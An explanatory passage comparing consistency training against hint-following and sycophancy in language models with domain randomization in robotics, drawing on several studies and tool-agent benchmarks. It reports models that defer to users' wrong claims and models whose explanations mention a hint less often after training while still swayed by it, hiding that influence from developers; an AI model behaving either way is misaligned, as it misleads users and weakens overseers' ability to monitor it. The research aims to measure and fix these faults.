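Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, did measure the harm. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with BCT, ACT and two later methods. On questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, they compared the effect of a hint naming the correct answer with that of a hint naming a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training made them follow both kinds far less, and the two rates fell by about the same amount. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2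 to +7 percentage points across the four methods. The models therefore lost useful help on questions where they needed it.

The way BCT sets its targets helps explain the loss. The hint was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but the target was still Gemma's own answer to the plain question. In 144 of those 239 questions, that answer disagreed with the hint and was therefore wrong. Training on those 144 questions taught Gemma to prefer a wrong answer over a correct hint. The same fault appears in the earlier example of the red and blue blocks, where a program changed the colours in a picture but kept the old action values.

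Correcting the targets did not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used the true answers to keep correct targets, fix wrong targets when the hint was right, and drop the remaining questions. The model then kept more of its response to correct hints, but also more of its response to wrong ones. They had hoped the loss of helpful influence would be at most half the loss of harmful influence. On Gemma, the ratio averaged 1.06 over several hint positions, compared with 1.26 for ordinary BCT.

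Their study tested only two models, which answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Some of the comparisons of correct and wrong hints were also exploratory rather than planned in advance. But other work has similar findings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which adopt more of a user's wrong claims also adopt more correct information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several ways of reducing sycophancy also made models worse at revising an answer in response to real evidence. It links the two behaviours to overlapping parts of the network, and reports modest improvements from trying to separate them.

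Consistency training can also hide the influence it fails to remove. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), models still swayed by a hint after BCT mentioned the hint much less often in their explanations, so a developer who relied on those explanations would find it harder to notice the influence.

### A hint that is right half the time

The closest counterpart to randomly coloured labels is in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on two-choice questions and added a made-up claim of consensus, such as that 90% of people choose one of the answers. The claim supported the correct answer in half the questions and the wrong one in the other half, so it carried no information about the right answer. The reward also penalized following a wrong claim but gave no bonus for agreeing with a correct one. Wang and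 colleagues argue that if a hint predicts the right answer even weakly, the best policy may use it, so a designer who wants a model to ignore hints has to remove that correlation.

Their validation results for the model Qwen3-4B, on 246 questions, give its accuracy with and without such a claim.

| | No claim | Claim supports the right answer | Claim supports the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
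| After training | 80.8% | 78.3% | 68.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its performance when the claim is right, and its accuracy with correct claims did rise (middle column). But training had improved the model's answers in general. Before training, a correct claim raised accuracy by about 5 points over no claim, and after training it gave no benefit. A wrong claim still lowered accuracy by 12 points, so the model had not learned to ignore claims altogether. On test questions from other subjects, accuracy with wrong claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, so the harm from wrong claims may depend on the subject.

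Whether this training is a mistake depends on how informative real users' claims are. If users are right 90% of the time, the trained model would average about 77% accuracy, based on the validation figures, while always agreeing with the user would give 90%. If their claims carry no information, as in training, always agreeing would give only 50%.

The trained model still responded to at least one kind of hint that was absent from training. When a prompt included the claim that research supported the correct answer, the model was right 89.4% of the time, well above its accuracy without a hint. A robot policy that starts from random weights has no earlier learning to draw on.

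### Tool-using agents and disrupted tools

*AgentRobustBench* applies domain randomization, a technique from robotics, to agents that call software tools. It starts from 199 requests, each with a known correct call, and adds 22 kinds of disturbance.

| What the benchmark disturbs | Examples | Typical fall in accuracy over 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent reads | Typing errors, reworded requests and descriptions | Under 5 points |
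| Available tools | A second tool with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | A wrong tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| What happens after a call | A timeout, a refused login, a rejected parameter | About 30 points |

For the first three rows, the correct call stays the same by construction. A typing error in a request for the weather does not change which tool reports the weather, so it is a true nuisance as long as the meaning remains clear. The disturbances in the third row are less straightforward, because speed and price can be good reasons to choose a tool in real use. In the benchmark, models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. The agent can see both the name and the description, so it should learn to trust the description.

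The training method tested with the benchmark replaced ordinary examples with disturbed ones of the first three kinds. A model with 3 billion parameters then averaged 46.3% on disturbed requests, against 40.4% when trained on clean examples. Accuracy on clean requests barely differed, at 64.3% and 63.8%, so there is no sign that the model lost information it needed for those. But the paper's list of disturbances puts the added suffix, such as "Fast", on the wrong tool, so a model could improve by avoiding names with suffixes instead of reading descriptions. That shortcut would fail in a tool library where a suffix marks the better tool. Wang and colleagues avoided this by making their hint right half the time.

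*RoTBench* (2024), one of the benchmarks from which *AgentRobustBench* takes its requests, shuffles all the tool names in some of its tests, so that a tool's name no longer matches its function. The correct name to call changes, and the test checks whether a model works out each tool's purpose from its description. A model trained only on shuffled names would learn that names mean nothing, which is untrue of most real tools.

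Errors after a call are the clearest case in which the best action may change. The agent can reasonably retry after a timeout, but it may need new credentials after a refused login, and it has to change the call after a rejected parameter. The benchmark gives full credit for all six kinds of error if the model's next call uses the correct tool, so it does not test whether the model distinguishes between errors. The model can still tell them apart because it receives the error message.

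The training examples contained no such errors, yet failures after an error fell from 808 to 702. The paper attributes this to greater persistence. The share of these failures in which the model gave up without making another call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%, while the share with a wrong call rose from 53.0% to 65.8%. About 140 fewer attempts ended in giving up, and about 34 more ended in a wrong call. The benchmark scores both outcomes as zero, but a wrong call can be much worse than giving up if the tool sends money or deletes files. A designer would then need a score that reflects the difference.

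### Where the comparison holds

With both the car and the first tests of consistency training, designers measured one kind of error and paid less attention to its opposite. Uber worried about braking for hazards that weren't there, and Irpan and colleagues tested whether models resisted wrong suggestions. In both cases, the remedy also weakened the response to correct signals. A robot designer makes the same mistake by checking only that a policy's behaviour stays the same when a needed variable changes. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing correct and wrong hints on the same questions, which is like testing a robot separately at each weight.

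Unlike consistency training, randomized training usually penalizes both kinds of mistake. The gripping robot's average return falls whether it drops a heavy object or crushes a light one. Consistency training rewards a model for matching the plain answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Where it breaks down

The cases also differ in what the designers changed, which affects the repair.

| Case | What the designers changed | Does the agent still receive the information? | What could restore the response? |
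|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that cannot sense a randomized weight | Conditions in training | No | A sensor or memory, with retraining |
| Robot trained with random label colours | Conditions in training | Yes, but it never learned what the colours mean | Retraining with realistic labels |
| Uber's car | Rules in the software | Yes, until the software discards it | New rules |
| Indifferent agent | The objective | Yes | A new objective |
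| Language model after consistency training | The target responses | Yes | Unclear, since corrected answers did not restore it selectively |
| Tool-using agent after randomized training | Prompts in training | Yes | Varied tool names, if the agent has learned a false rule about them |

Indifference changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas randomization changes the evidence it has to act on. A better sensor can therefore repair the gripping robot but not the indifferent agent. Telling the robot an object's weight raises its best average from 6 to 10. Telling the indifferent agent that someone is about to press its button doesn't change what it does, because it maximizes $N(a)$ whatever the probability of a press.

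A warehouse worker told to ignore the coloured labels can still see them, may notice that boxes with red labels are always heavy, and can ask whether the instruction is a mistake. If the manager withdraws the instruction, the worker can use the labels at once. A policy trained with random colours has no instruction to question or withdraw, and it must be retrained before it can use the labels.

Language models fall somewhere between the worker and the robot. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* included prompts that warned a model against deferring to the user. A developer can delete such a prompt, but while it is in place, it can have the unintended effect of making the model less willing to accept correct information.

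Consistency training changes the model's weights but seems to leave much of the original response in place. Gupta and colleagues put every hint before the question during training. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and the method that matches attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. They also identified a few attention heads, parts of the network that carry the hint to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values without a hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that hints still caused, so the trained models evidently still carried information from the hint, at least in those cases. A robot trained from scratch with meaningless labels may have no such pathway, so its designer would have to teach it what the labels mean.
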